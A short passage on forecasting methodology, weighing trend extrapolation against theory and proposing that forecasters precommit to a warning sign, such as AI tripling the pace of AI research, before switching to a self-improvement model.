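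If forecasters rely on trends until they no longer apply, and on theory after that, theory is used mostly for questions that nobody can check for years, so it is tested less than trends are. Forecasters must also decide when a trend no longer applies, and one who decides this after seeing the outcome can explain away any result. Naming the warning sign in advance partly solves this problem. For instance, a forecaster could commit to trusting the trend until AI has tripled the pace of AI research for six months, and then switching to a model of self-improvement. If the change were very sudden, though, six months might be too long to wait.
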